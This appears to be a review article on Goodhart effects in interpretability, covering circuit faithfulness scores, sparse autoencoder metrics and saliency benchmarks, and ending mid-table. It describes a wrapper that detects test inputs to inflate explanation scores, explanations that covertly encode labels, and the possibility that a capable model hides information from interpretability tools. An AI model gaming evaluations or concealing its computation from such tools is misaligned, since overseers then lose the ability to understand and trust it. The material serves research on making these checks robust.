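# Goodhart effects in interpretability: when explanations are optimized against their own quality scores

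## How explanations of neural networks are scored, and why optimizing a score can mislead

Mechanistic interpretability is machine-learning research into how a trained neural network produces its outputs: which internal parts contribute, what information they pass to one another, and what they compute. Training adjusts a network's parameters, often billions of them, but nobody chooses the procedure the network ends up using, so researchers have to reconstruct it afterwards. They increasingly leave that work to a program that tries many candidate explanations, gives each a numerical score, and keeps the best. According to Goodhart's law, a principle from economics, a measure becomes a worse guide once people optimize it. An explanation chosen for its high score may therefore misdescribe the network.

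### Circuits and ablations

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. The intermediate numbers it computes for a given input are its activations. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers have as components attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at each position. Each component reads from a shared vector, the residual stream, and adds its result to it. After any layer, the stream is the encoding of the input plus the outputs of all components up to that point. This additive structure lets researchers draw the network as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges.

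The mechanism of a behaviour is the computation the trained network uses to produce it. A circuit is a subset of the network's components or connections that someone claims carries out the behaviour, and that claim can be wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, presents circuits as subgraphs that describe an underlying mechanism.

Indirect object identification is a much-studied example. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a language model should continue with "Mary". *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses as its reference a version of the published circuit for this task that keeps 963 edges. Nobody can check every alternative, since even a graph with 100 edges has about 10³⁰ subgraphs. Researchers therefore automate the search and use a score to guide it.

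To score a circuit, researchers usually switch off the rest of the network. An ablation replaces an internal activation with zero, with an average over many inputs, or with the value it takes on a different input, so as to remove the information it carries. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use the last kind, because the replaced component then only takes values that it could really have taken. They define the faithfulness score as

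faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full network) − m(nothing)).

Here m measures performance on the task, such as the network's raw output for the right answer minus its raw output for a particular wrong one. "Nothing" means the network with every component ablated. The score is 0 if the circuit recovers none of the full network's performance and 1 if it recovers all of it. It can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that hurt performance. Mueller and colleagues therefore distinguish finding the components that help performance from finding all the components that affect it, two goals that earlier work had often mixed. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small changes in how components are ablated often change the score significantly.

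### Sparse autoencoders

Whole components, and even single neurons, are often awkward units for an explanation, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Each entry is called a latent. It has a fixed direction in the space of activations and, for each input, an activation of its own, which is zero most of the time. The SAE's first half computes the latent activations z from the model's activation vector x. Its second half multiplies each latent's direction by its activation and adds up the results, which gives the reconstruction x̂. In the basic version that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out, training minimizes

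‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, the second is the sum of the latents' activations, and λ sets how heavily that sum counts. The penalty pushes the SAE towards using few latents at a time. The hope is that each latent will then correspond to one recognizable concept.

Three scores are common for SAEs. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a way of training SAEs, computes it as one minus the ratio of the average squared reconstruction error to the average squared distance of the activations from their mean.

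Loss recovered measures whether the model still works when it has to run on the reconstructions. A language model's loss is its average penalty for giving low probability to the word that actually comes next, so lower is better. Suppose that the loss is 3.0 for the original model, 11.0 when a researcher sets the activations at one layer to zero, and 3.4 when the SAE's reconstructions take their place. The ablation costs 8.0, and the reconstructions win back 7.6 of that:

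loss recovered = (11.0 − 3.4) / (11.0 − 3.0) = 95%.

On this scale, an SAE that outputs only zeros gets 0% and a perfect one gets 100%, as *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes. The score depends on the baseline. If a milder ablation had raised the loss only to 7.0, the same SAE would have scored 90%. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports 98.2% against the zero baseline for an SAE with 16 million latents, but its preferred measure is the compute needed to train a language model to the same loss.

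Auto-interpretability scoring evaluates each latent separately. A language model first reads passages that activate the latent and writes a short description of it. Using only this description, a language model then predicts which passages in a new set will activate the latent. The set includes random passages and passages that activate the latent to different degrees. In Karvonen and colleagues' procedure, the score is the accuracy of these predictions.

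### What the search maximizes and what the researcher wants

Loss recovered depends only on the reconstruction, so two SAEs with quite different dictionaries can get the same score by producing the same reconstruction. Faithfulness has the same weakness because it compares outputs. Barez and colleagues call the general difficulty the proxy fidelity problem. Two networks can give the same output while running different internal algorithms, so a simplified stand-in for a model may contain features and circuits that the model lacks.

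Let E be a candidate explanation, S(E) its score, and M(E) the degree to which E agrees with the mechanism. The search returns the candidate with the highest S(E). The researcher wants a high M(E), but nobody can observe M(E) directly for an ordinary trained model. Chanin (2026) explains in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that SAE research relies on proxy scores because the true features of a language model are unknown. Researchers can compare an explanation with a known answer only in artificial settings. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to implement a circuit they had specified in advance, and Chanin used synthetic activations with 16,384 known feature directions.

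Geng and colleagues describe circuit discovery in nearly these terms, and they measured one consequence on ordinary language models. They took circuits of equal size that four automated search methods had found on four tasks, and computed each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts. They then measured how well each circuit did the task on 100 different prompts, mostly by counting how often its answer matched the full model's. Depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the second measure in 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs. Some of these reversals may be harmless, since a tiny shift in probabilities can flip an answer when two words are almost tied. Matching answers is also necessary but not sufficient for sharing a mechanism, so the rate at which choosing by faithfulness selects the circuit with the lower M(E) could be higher or lower than these figures.

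### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and distinguishes four ways this happens.

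Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever a score is an imprecise proxy for quality, because selecting for a high score selects partly for quality and partly for lucky error. Chanin found an example among four variants of one SAE design. On several benchmark metrics, a different variant scored highest in each of three training runs with different random seeds.

In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, a proxy is correlated with the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes. Karvonen and colleagues describe the limiting case for SAEs, in which the dictionary is so large that a single active latent could reconstruct any activation perfectly, yet the researcher would learn nothing useful about the model.

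In the causal variant of Goodhart's law, someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, as when a teacher raises grades by altering them. An SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by shrinking every latent's activation and lengthening the directions to compensate, but just as many latents stay active. Barez and colleagues note that developers usually fix the length of the directions to prevent this.

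The adversarial variant involves a second agent with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the (possibly apocryphal) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. In interpretability, the second agent would be the model under study. Barez and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently capable model might learn to encode information in forms that published or deployed tools do not detect.

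Only this last possibility requires anything like a motive. A search can favor inflated scores without any intent to exploit them, because it compares candidates only by score. A candidate whose score is too high has an advantage over an equally good one whose score is accurate, whatever caused the error. With more candidates, it is more likely that at least one will have a score that is far too high.

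### The best of 1,000 candidates

The regressional case is easy to calculate. Suppose that a program tries 1,000 circuits, each with a true score of 80 points. The program estimates each score from a limited sample of prompts, which adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. Most of the estimates will fall between 75 and 85, but the program reports the highest one. The largest of 1,000 independent normal draws is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Since 3.24 × 5 ≈ 16, the winning circuit scores about 96, even though it is no better than the other 999.

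The inflation grows slowly with the size of the search, from about 8 points for the best of 10 candidates to 12.5 for the best of 100 and 24 for the best of a million. In real searches, candidate circuits overlap and are usually tested on the same prompts, so their errors are correlated, which reduces the inflation. But real searches also often cover far more than 1,000 candidates, which increases it.

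Selection still helps if the candidates differ in quality. Suppose their true quality is also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of about 7.1, and the highest of 1,000 scores is about 23 points above the average. Half of that lead comes from true quality and half from noise. The regressional effect alone therefore makes the score overstate the winner's quality, but it does not make the winner a worse choice than a random candidate.

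The amount of noise varies widely between scores. Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The auto-interpretability score averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so two SAEs scored once each have to differ by about 0.016 before the difference is reliable. For one setting of a benchmark metric called targeted probe perturbation, the standard deviation was 23% of the mean. These figures cover only the noise in scoring, and retraining the SAE from another seed adds more.

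### Why fresh data removes only part of the error

To correct for lucky error, researchers can score the winning circuit again on data that wasn't used to choose it. In the example, the noise in the new sample is unrelated to why the circuit was selected, so the expected score falls back from 96 to 80. MIB builds in this safeguard by running the final comparison on a private test set that researchers never see. They find circuits on a training split and tune their methods on a validation split.

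A second kind of error survives the treatment. Write the observed score as

observed score = M(E) + B(E) + noise,

with B(E) for the part of the gap that belongs to the explanation and the scoring procedure, and would be the same on any sample of prompts. Fresh data replaces the noise and leaves B(E) where it was. Take one circuit with M = 70 and B = 20, and another with M = 85 and B = 0. With unlimited data the first scores exactly 90 and the second exactly 85, and the search returns the worse one every time. More prompts give a better estimate of S(E), and S(E) is the wrong quantity.

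Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, make the same distinction for machine learning in general. Estimation error arises because training uses a finite sample instead of the full range of cases. Misspecification is the gap between the formal objective and what the developer meant by it, and it would remain even if training satisfied the objective perfectly. They also argue that under strong optimization the intended goal plausibly becomes negatively correlated with the proxy, so further optimization does harm. Their argument concerns general-purpose AI systems and depends on how misspecification behaves at high scores. For circuits and dictionaries, this is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between scores.

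Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that gains on the usual proxy scores did not reliably carry over to more practical tests. One design, the Matryoshka SAE, did slightly worse on the usual scores but substantially better on tests of whether separate concepts get separate latents. This result calls for some caution, because Chanin later concluded that two of those tests, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, should not be used to evaluate SAEs. But the Matryoshka design also led on RAVEL, which measures whether one fact about an entity can be changed while related facts stay the same, and Chanin found that scores on the most repeatable part of RAVEL varied very little between seeds.

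For circuits, Geng and colleagues traced part of the gap to the ablation, which changes the inputs to components inside the circuit. A circuit can then score well because it happens to suit the replacement values. Of 100 misrankings chosen for their persistence, 96 reversed when the researchers restored selected signals from the intact model. Testing on new prompts with the same ablation would not remove this error. Detecting it requires information from outside the score, such as a network whose mechanism is known by construction or a test whose result was not used in the search.

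## 2018 to 2023: faithfulness scores for highlighted words are inflated

The gap between a score and the mechanism also appears with a much simpler kind of explanation, which marks the parts of an input that a network relied on. For example, when a classifier labels a film review as positive or negative, a second program called a saliency method highlights the words that mattered most. For a photograph, it highlights pixels. Some saliency methods use the gradient, which measures how much the output would change after a small change in one input number. Others, such as LIME, delete parts of the input and record how the output changes. Highlights leave out all the computation between input and output, but they can still be wrong about which parts of the input the network relied on.

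### Saliency maps of randomized networks

Researchers often judged saliency methods by eye. A map that covered the bird in a picture of a bird looked like a good explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this habit on Inception v3, an image classifier. They replaced its trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and recomputed the maps at each stage. The fully randomized network is a null model, because it has the same architecture but none of the learning. A map that reflects what the network learned should change a lot as the network is randomized.

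Maps from the plain gradient changed, but those from Guided BackProp, which discards negative values while calculating the gradient, stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomized. With integrated gradients, another popular method, the outline of the bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, but the signs of the map, which separate evidence for a label from evidence against it, soon bore no relation to the original. The method roughly multiplies the gradient by the input, so the picture stays visible even when the gradient is noise. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced very similar images.

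*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later found that every method it tested that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomization. The check is still used for image models, for instance in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), and researchers have since run a similar control on SAEs. But it can only rule methods out, because a map may depend on the weights and still mark the wrong pixels. Anyone choosing between two methods that pass therefore needs another measure.

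### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark for methods that highlight the words behind a text classifier's answer. Research groups had been using different datasets and metrics, which made their methods hard to compare. ERASER put seven datasets into one format, with human annotations of the words or sentences that support each answer. Agreement with these annotations shows that a highlight is plausible to people, but the classifier may have relied on something else, so the benchmark also has two scores for faithfulness.

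Write x for the full text, ŷ for the label the classifier predicts, ê for the highlighted words and x∖ê for the text without them. f(ŷ | x) is the classifier's confidence in ŷ, as a probability, when it receives x. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, define

sufficiency = f(ŷ | ê) − f(ŷ | x)

comprehensiveness = f(ŷ | x) − f(ŷ | x∖ê).

Sufficiency is high if the highlighted words alone keep the classifier confident, and comprehensiveness is high if removing them lowers its confidence. Sufficiency here has the opposite sign from ERASER's version, so that higher is better for both.

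Suppose a classifier reads "I like this movie. The acting is great." and predicts "positive" with confidence 0.7. Without the highlighted words its confidence is 0.4, and with only those words it is 0.6. Comprehensiveness is then 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, and sufficiency is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1. Since confidence has to stay between 0 and 1, comprehensiveness can't exceed 0.7 here and sufficiency can't exceed 0.3. The same limit on the total holds for any starting confidence, because f(ŷ | x) cancels when the two formulas are added:

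sufficiency + comprehensiveness = f(ŷ | ê) − f(ŷ | x∖ê).

The right-hand side is one probability minus another, so it is at most 1.

The sum also contains no term for the original text, so it depends entirely on how the classifier treats fragments, which are unlike anything in its training data. Confidence could fall because the missing words mattered, or only because the remaining text is strange. Training on whole reviews does little to determine how the classifier handles a few disconnected words, so someone who controls the classifier can change that behaviour without affecting its ordinary use.

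### A wrapper that detects the test

Hsia and colleagues did this with a program that wraps around an existing classifier and saliency method. They built a training set from every original text, its highlighted words alone, and the text without those words. On this set they trained a second network, the case detector, to identify which of the three kinds of input it had received. For the two kinds of fragment, it also had to identify which label the classifier had predicted for the full text, so with two labels there are five cases.

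What the wrapper does next depends on the case:

- A whole text goes to the original classifier, whose answer the wrapper returns unchanged.
- For the highlighted words of a text with label y, the wrapper reports confidence 1 in y.
- For a text with label y whose highlighted words are missing, it reports confidence 0 in y and 1 in some other label.

In the example, sufficiency rises from −0.1 to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and comprehensiveness rises from 0.3 to 0.7 − 0 = 0.7. Their sum reaches the maximum of 1, although the prediction and highlights for the review have not changed.

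On Movies, a set of film reviews, the researchers highlighted the top 10% of each text and obtained these scores:

| Highlighting method | Comprehensiveness, original | With wrapper | Combined score, original | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

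The classifier's F1 score, which measures how well it predicts the labels, was 92.4 in every row. Almost all the gain came from comprehensiveness, because the original classifier was still 77.7% confident on average after losing the highlighted words, and the wrapper could lower that confidence much further. The wrapper's combined score fell short of 1 mainly because the case detector made mistakes. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the detector for LIME was 99.8% accurate and the combined score reached 1.00.

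Random highlights with the wrapper beat every genuine method without it. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, random highlights with the wrapper scored 0.47, and the best method without it scored 0.11. The random-highlight scores for Movies and BoolQ are identical, which looks like a copying error, but the finding doesn't depend on them.

The wrapper matters even if no honest researcher would submit it. Hsia and colleagues argue that people are supposed to optimize a benchmark, and that a good one makes the effort worthwhile, as the competition to lower error on the ImageNet image collection did for computer vision. Also, on real reviews the wrapped and unwrapped systems give the same answers with the same highlights, yet their combined scores differ by 0.73 when attention is the highlighting method, so the quality of the highlights can't explain the difference.

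### Highlights that encode the answer

DeYoung and colleagues exempted one family of systems from the faithfulness scores. These systems first extract some words and then classify the text from those words alone, so the final step necessarily uses the extracted words. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed that this can guarantee little when the two steps are trained together.

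Jethani and colleagues studied L2X, in which a selector network receives the whole input and picks a few features, and a predictor network has to produce the label from those features. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy with a single pixel per image. One pixel's value cannot distinguish ten digits, so the selector was in effect classifying the image itself and then picking a pixel whose position stood for the digit, and the predictor had learned which digit each position represented. Jethani and colleagues proved that such an objective favors this behavior. The optimal solution selects at most one feature if the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as labels (an MNIST image has 784 pixels for 10 labels), and each selected feature is penalized.

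EVAL-X tests for such codes with a separate evaluator network, trained on inputs from which each feature was deleted with probability one half. Because the deletions are random, the pattern of missing pixels is unrelated to the label, and the evaluator can't learn a code from it. The training also exposes the evaluator to fragments, so they are no longer unfamiliar inputs. The evaluator then predicts the label from the highlighted features alone. Given L2X's single pixels, its accuracy was 11.4%, about chance. ROAR, an earlier remedy for unfamiliar fragments, retrains a network on inputs masked according to the explanations, but the retrained network can learn the code too.

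Jethani and colleagues also built a selector, REAL-X, whose predictor learns from random deletions in the same way. Its highlights scored 86.7% on EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the highlights from REAL-X and three other methods on 50 chest X-rays, and REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, where 1 is best. This was an external test, because the radiologists' judgement played no part in training, but they judged whether the highlighted regions sufficed for a diagnosis, not whether the network had used them. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) raises a related objection to EVAL-X, that the evaluator is a different network from the one that does the task, so its results may not reflect faithfulness to the task network.

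Hsia and colleagues then achieved high EVAL-X scores with highlights that used nothing about the classifier except its predictions. For each word in the training reviews, they computed how much more frequent it is under one label than under the other. Given a new review, they obtained the classifier's prediction and highlighted the words most typical of that label. With 10 words per review, the evaluator was right 83.7% of the time, and with 100 words 92.4%, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on whole reviews. The researchers count a fall of more than 10% as detection, so only the single-word highlights, at 61.5%, were detected.

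Their other attack uses the evaluator to find any one word that produces the desired label, then highlights that word. With access to the evaluator's weights, the attack can match the classifier's accuracy exactly. Without access, the researchers trained four imitations of the evaluator and combined their votes. This version escaped detection on both of EVAL-X's measures at 50 words or more.

EVAL-X catches arbitrary codes, such as a pixel position that stands for "seven", but has much more trouble with codes made of words that suggest the label. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives an example like "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." A method could use "not great" to classify the review as negative and then highlight "terrible", which describes the day. An evaluator that receives only "terrible" will also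 predict "negative". In film reviews the typical words are often the real evidence, so some of Hsia and colleagues' highlights were probably right. But their frequency method would produce the same highlights for any two classifiers that make the same predictions, even if the classifiers work very differently.

The wrapper changes the model's behaviour on masked inputs but not the explanation, and it requires someone who controls the model and wants a better score. Encoding information in the highlights changes the explanation itself and can arise without that intent, as when ordinary training on L2X's objective produced its one-pixel code. Automated searches for circuits and dictionaries also adjust the explanation, so they carry the same risk.

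### Wear on a leaderboard, and attempts at repair

In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) argue that a score can lose its value even if it was valid at first. People trust a score because it tracks quality among the systems that exist at the time. Once it is the only criterion on a leaderboard, people build new systems to raise it, and nobody has checked whether it still tracks quality for those systems.

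They looked for this on the leaderboard of HotpotQA, where systems answer questions and cite supporting sentences from Wikipedia. The leaderboard ranks systems by how well their answers and citations overlap with human annotations. The researchers had 75 crowdworkers rate the output of ten submitted systems and five artificial ones. Over successive 12-month windows of submissions, the correlation between the leaderboard score and the ratings fell from moderately positive to weak, and in some cases became negative. This evidence is thin because each window contains only a few of the ten systems. The ratings also measure how useful and understandable people find the explanations, and Schuff and colleagues assume that the explanations are faithful. They suspect that ranking by several scores would have slowed the decline. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a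 systematic review, was more hopeful about optimization and suggested using explanation metrics as objectives in model training.

Hsia and colleagues consider the ERASER and EVAL-X scores unfit to serve as benchmarks, but think a rigorous measure of some useful notion of saliency may still emerge. They point out that researchers criticized and discarded several formal definitions of privacy before settling on differential privacy.

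Puli and colleagues took up the challenge with a definition. Let v be the set of features a method selects and a their values. The explanation encodes if

q(y | features v have values a, and the method selected v) ≠ q(y | features v have values a),

where q is the true probability of label y. In words, the choice of features reveals something about the label that their values do not.

The explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score provably never encodes. This is consistent with the attacks because the proof allows explanations of any size, while in practice people want short ones. Take three fair coin flips a, b and c. If c is 1, the label copies a with probability 0.9, and if c is 0, it copies b with probability 0.9. A method that may highlight only one flip can encode by showing a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. An evaluator trained on random deletions will predict that the label equals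 whichever flip it receives, and it will be right 90% of the time. Always highlighting a gives 70%, and always highlighting c gives 50%. The encoding explanation therefore scores highest, although it hides c, which determines whether the label depends on a or b.

Puli and colleagues' repaired score, STRIPE-X, also measures how much the selection reveals about the label beyond what the selected values reveal, which is zero exactly when the explanation does not encode. They proved that STRIPE-X ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. The proof uses the true probabilities, but in practice researchers have to estimate them. When they applied STRIPE-X to a large language model's explanations of film-review sentiment, they found encoding even though their prompt had asked for explanations that do not encode.

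## 2021 to 2024: circuit search makes faithfulness its objective, and the score proves to depend on the ablation

Researchers use circuits to try to describe the computation that highlighted words leave out. At first they traced circuits by hand, then checked the finished circuit with a faithfulness score. By 2023 they had programs that searched for circuits automatically, using much the same score to select which parts to keep.

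### A circuit traced by hand

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They measured the model's preference by the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next word before converting scores to probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences of this type, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher than the other 99.3% of the time.

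A model can solve the task by finding all the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. The circuit has a main group of heads for each step. Duplicate token heads, active at the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use that signal to turn the name mover heads' attention away from "John". The name mover heads, active at the end of the sentence, then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. These three groups and four others contain 26 heads in total.

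The researchers worked backwards from the output. They replaced what a head sends along particular paths with what it would have sent for a sentence with three unrelated names, and recorded how far the logit difference fell. Then they tested each head's supposed job separately. To check that the name movers copy names, for example, they used a test that doesn't depend on the faithfulness score. They computed from the weights what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the top five words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

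Two of the other groups make the circuit harder to score. Negative name mover heads make the right answer less likely. Backup name mover heads do little in normal operation, but take over the copying when someone ablates the regular name movers. Ablating a head can therefore change what other heads do, as well as removing that head's own contribution.

For the final check, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. They used the average instead of zero because later components may rely on a head's average output, and zeroing it could disrupt them. The average preserves the fact that a head is outputting some name but removes which name it is. The circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. The 26 heads do only part of the computation, since the MLPs stayed in place and the model can't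 do the task without them.

Wang and colleagues also wanted the circuit to be complete, meaning that it contains everything the model uses for the task, and minimal, meaning that it contains nothing irrelevant. Faithfulness isn't enough, because a circuit without the backup heads could still score well. If a researcher then ablated the name movers in both that circuit and the full model, the model would still produce the name and the circuit would not. A complete circuit should behave like the model after any such extra removal, but testing every removal is impractical, since 26 heads alone have about 67 million subsets. To pass the minimality test, a head must make a difference after some set of other heads is removed, which is how backup heads qualify. The published circuit did clearly better than a naive circuit that was also faithful, but it failed the hardest tests.

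### Greedy removal and learned masks

Tracing a circuit this way takes a lot of skilled labour. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, split the work into three steps: choose a behaviour and a metric, choose how finely to divide the network, and remove connections until only the important ones remain. They automated the last step with an algorithm called ACDC.

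ACDC compares a circuit with the full model by their KL divergence. If the model gives each possible next word y the probability p(y) and the circuit gives it q(y), then

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y)),

which is 0 when the two agree exactly and grows as they diverge. If the model is certain of "Mary" and the circuit is split evenly between "Mary" and "John", the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69.

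The algorithm starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each component, it tests the incoming edges one at a time, replacing the value each edge carries with its value on a corrupted prompt, which is altered so that the behaviour should disappear. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently; otherwise it restores the edge. In one test, the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small had to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had found.

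A greedy search like this has predictable weaknesses. If two edges carry the same information and the model needs only one, ACDC will remove whichever it visits first and then keep the other because it now looks essential. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order of visits affected the result. The threshold also limits how much each removal can add to the divergence, but not the total, so a thousand removals that each add 0.001 can produce a divergence of 1.

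The alternative is to judge all the edges or components together by learning a mask. Cao, Sanh and Rush introduced a method of this kind, subnetwork probing, in 2021. They were looking for a part of a network that retained enough information for a simple classifier to read off a linguistic property. Conmy and colleagues adapted it to circuits by removing the classifier, using KL divergence as the measure of success, and replacing switched-off activations with corrupted ones instead of zeros. In this form the search looks for the mask z that minimizes

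average D(full model ‖ circuit z) + λ · (number of switches on in z),

where λ sets the price of size.

Gradient descent can't adjust a switch that is only ever on or off, so during training each switch takes values between 0 and 1. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, gave every edge its own switch. Write y for what an edge normally carries and ỹ for its value on the corrupted prompt. The receiving component gets

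z · y + (1 − z) · ỹ,

so a switch at 0.3 passes on a blend that is 30% normal. Random noise, stretched slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and then cut off at the ends, makes many switches land exactly on 0 or 1. The network's own weights stay fixed. In place of a constant price λ, Edge Pruning has a target for the share of edges to remove, and its loss is

D + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²,

where s is the share removed so far and t is the target, which rises during training. The two λ values also change during training, to keep up the pressure. At the end a threshold turns every switch fully on or off.

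Both objectives measure a circuit's output and size, but not its mechanism. This allows the failures that researchers would study in 2025 and 2026 with cancelling components and with masks on random weights.

Edge Pruning is a very good optimizer. On indirect object identification with 200 training examples, it found a circuit with 3.4% of GPT-2 small's edges and a divergence of 0.25. ACDC's circuit of the same size had a divergence of 0.92, which is worse than a coin flip between the two names. Bhaskar and colleagues measured these scores on prompts they had kept out of the search, whereas earlier researchers had scored circuits on the same prompts they used to find them. They also applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges, on the task of evaluating expressions like "(not False) and True". A circuit with 1,041 edges got 79.25% of them right, close to the full model's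 82%, but the two gave the same answer on only 90% of the prompts.

### The case for optimizing faithfulness

Another way to judge a search method is to check whether it finds the circuits that people have already traced by hand. Conmy and colleagues did this, counting each edge as correct if it was in the published circuit. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) argued in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that such overlap is a poor substitute for testing whether the circuit works.

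Hanna and colleagues studied edge attribution patching, a fast approximation that uses the gradient to estimate what would happen if each edge were switched to its corrupted value. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass, while direct testing needs a separate run for each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. Because the gradient can be close to zero at the normal input even when fully switching an edge would change the output a lot, they also built a version that averages the gradient over several points between the normal and corrupted inputs.

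The original approximation was known for high overlap with manual circuits, but high overlap did not guarantee faithfulness. The smallest circuit it found that contained at least 90% of the heads in the published indirect-object circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. The corresponding figure for Greater-Than was 51%. On subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are"), the approximation produced circuits that overlapped heavily with one built from direct tests but performed much worse, probably because they lacked a single edge, from the input to the first MLP.

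Hanna and colleagues then ran each task's circuit on the other tasks to test whether shared components imply a shared mechanism. Across all pairs of tasks, overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86. As expected, circuits with almost nothing in common failed on each other's tasks and near-identical circuits succeeded, but overlap was much less informative in the middle range. For example, the circuit for naming a category ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems") shared a moderate number of components with the circuit for naming the country of a capital. The category circuit achieved a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit achieved 0.2 on the category task.

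The manual circuits may also be wrong. Bhaskar and colleagues point out that people who trace circuits test one ablation at a time and can miss interactions, so a search that finds a different circuit may have found a better one. Faithfulness can be measured without a manual circuit to compare against, and a circuit that behaves nothing like the model can hardly explain it. These are better reasons for requiring faithfulness than for maximizing it. On the category task, Hanna and colleagues' method with a KL objective reached full faithfulness while circuits based on direct tests did not, but they suspected it might have left out heads that hurt performance but are still part of how the model works. They also expect that many circuits will reach any given level of faithfulness but few of them will be complete.

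Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning 12 times on each of three tasks, from different random starting points. The circuits for a given task had nearly the same size and nearly the same divergence, but a typical pair shared only about 50% to 70% of their combined edges. At the lower end, if the two circuits are equal in size, a third of the edges in each are missing from the other. Perhaps the model contains redundant routes and each run picked some of them, but the scores are too similar to favor one circuit over another.

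A circuit can also score well because of a flaw in the metric. The standard score for Greater-Than is the probability on valid years minus the probability on invalid ones, and Bhaskar and colleagues noticed that a circuit could game it by always predicting 99. They added a stricter measure that counts only the ten years on each side of the cutoff. They also removed single edges from the circuit and from the full model and compared the effects. Edges that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit, but some edges affected only the circuit. They advise confirming on the full model anything learned from a circuit, and warn that a circuit with perfect faithfulness can still misrepresent the model's computation.

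Researchers have a trustworthy answer key in one setting, models built with Tracr. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so the algorithm is known in advance. Two such models have become standard tests. Reverse reverses a list, and X-Proportion reports at each position what share of the characters so far are x's. Edge Pruning recovered the reference circuits of both perfectly. This is the best evidence that optimizing faithfulness can find the true circuit, but the models have only two and three layers, and the search on Reverse needed careful tuning to avoid removing too few edges or too many.

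ACDC did poorly on both compiled models, X-Proportion and Reverse, when it replaced activations with their values on corrupted prompts. When it replaced them with zeros, it recovered both perfectly at any threshold above zero. Edge Pruning's perfect results also came from replacing activations with zeros.

### From 87% to more than 100%

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders examine how much faithfulness scores depend on such details. They list six choices that together define an ablation. The right-hand column shows the choices Wang and colleagues made when they obtained 87%.

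| Choice | Options | For the 87% score |
|---|---|---|
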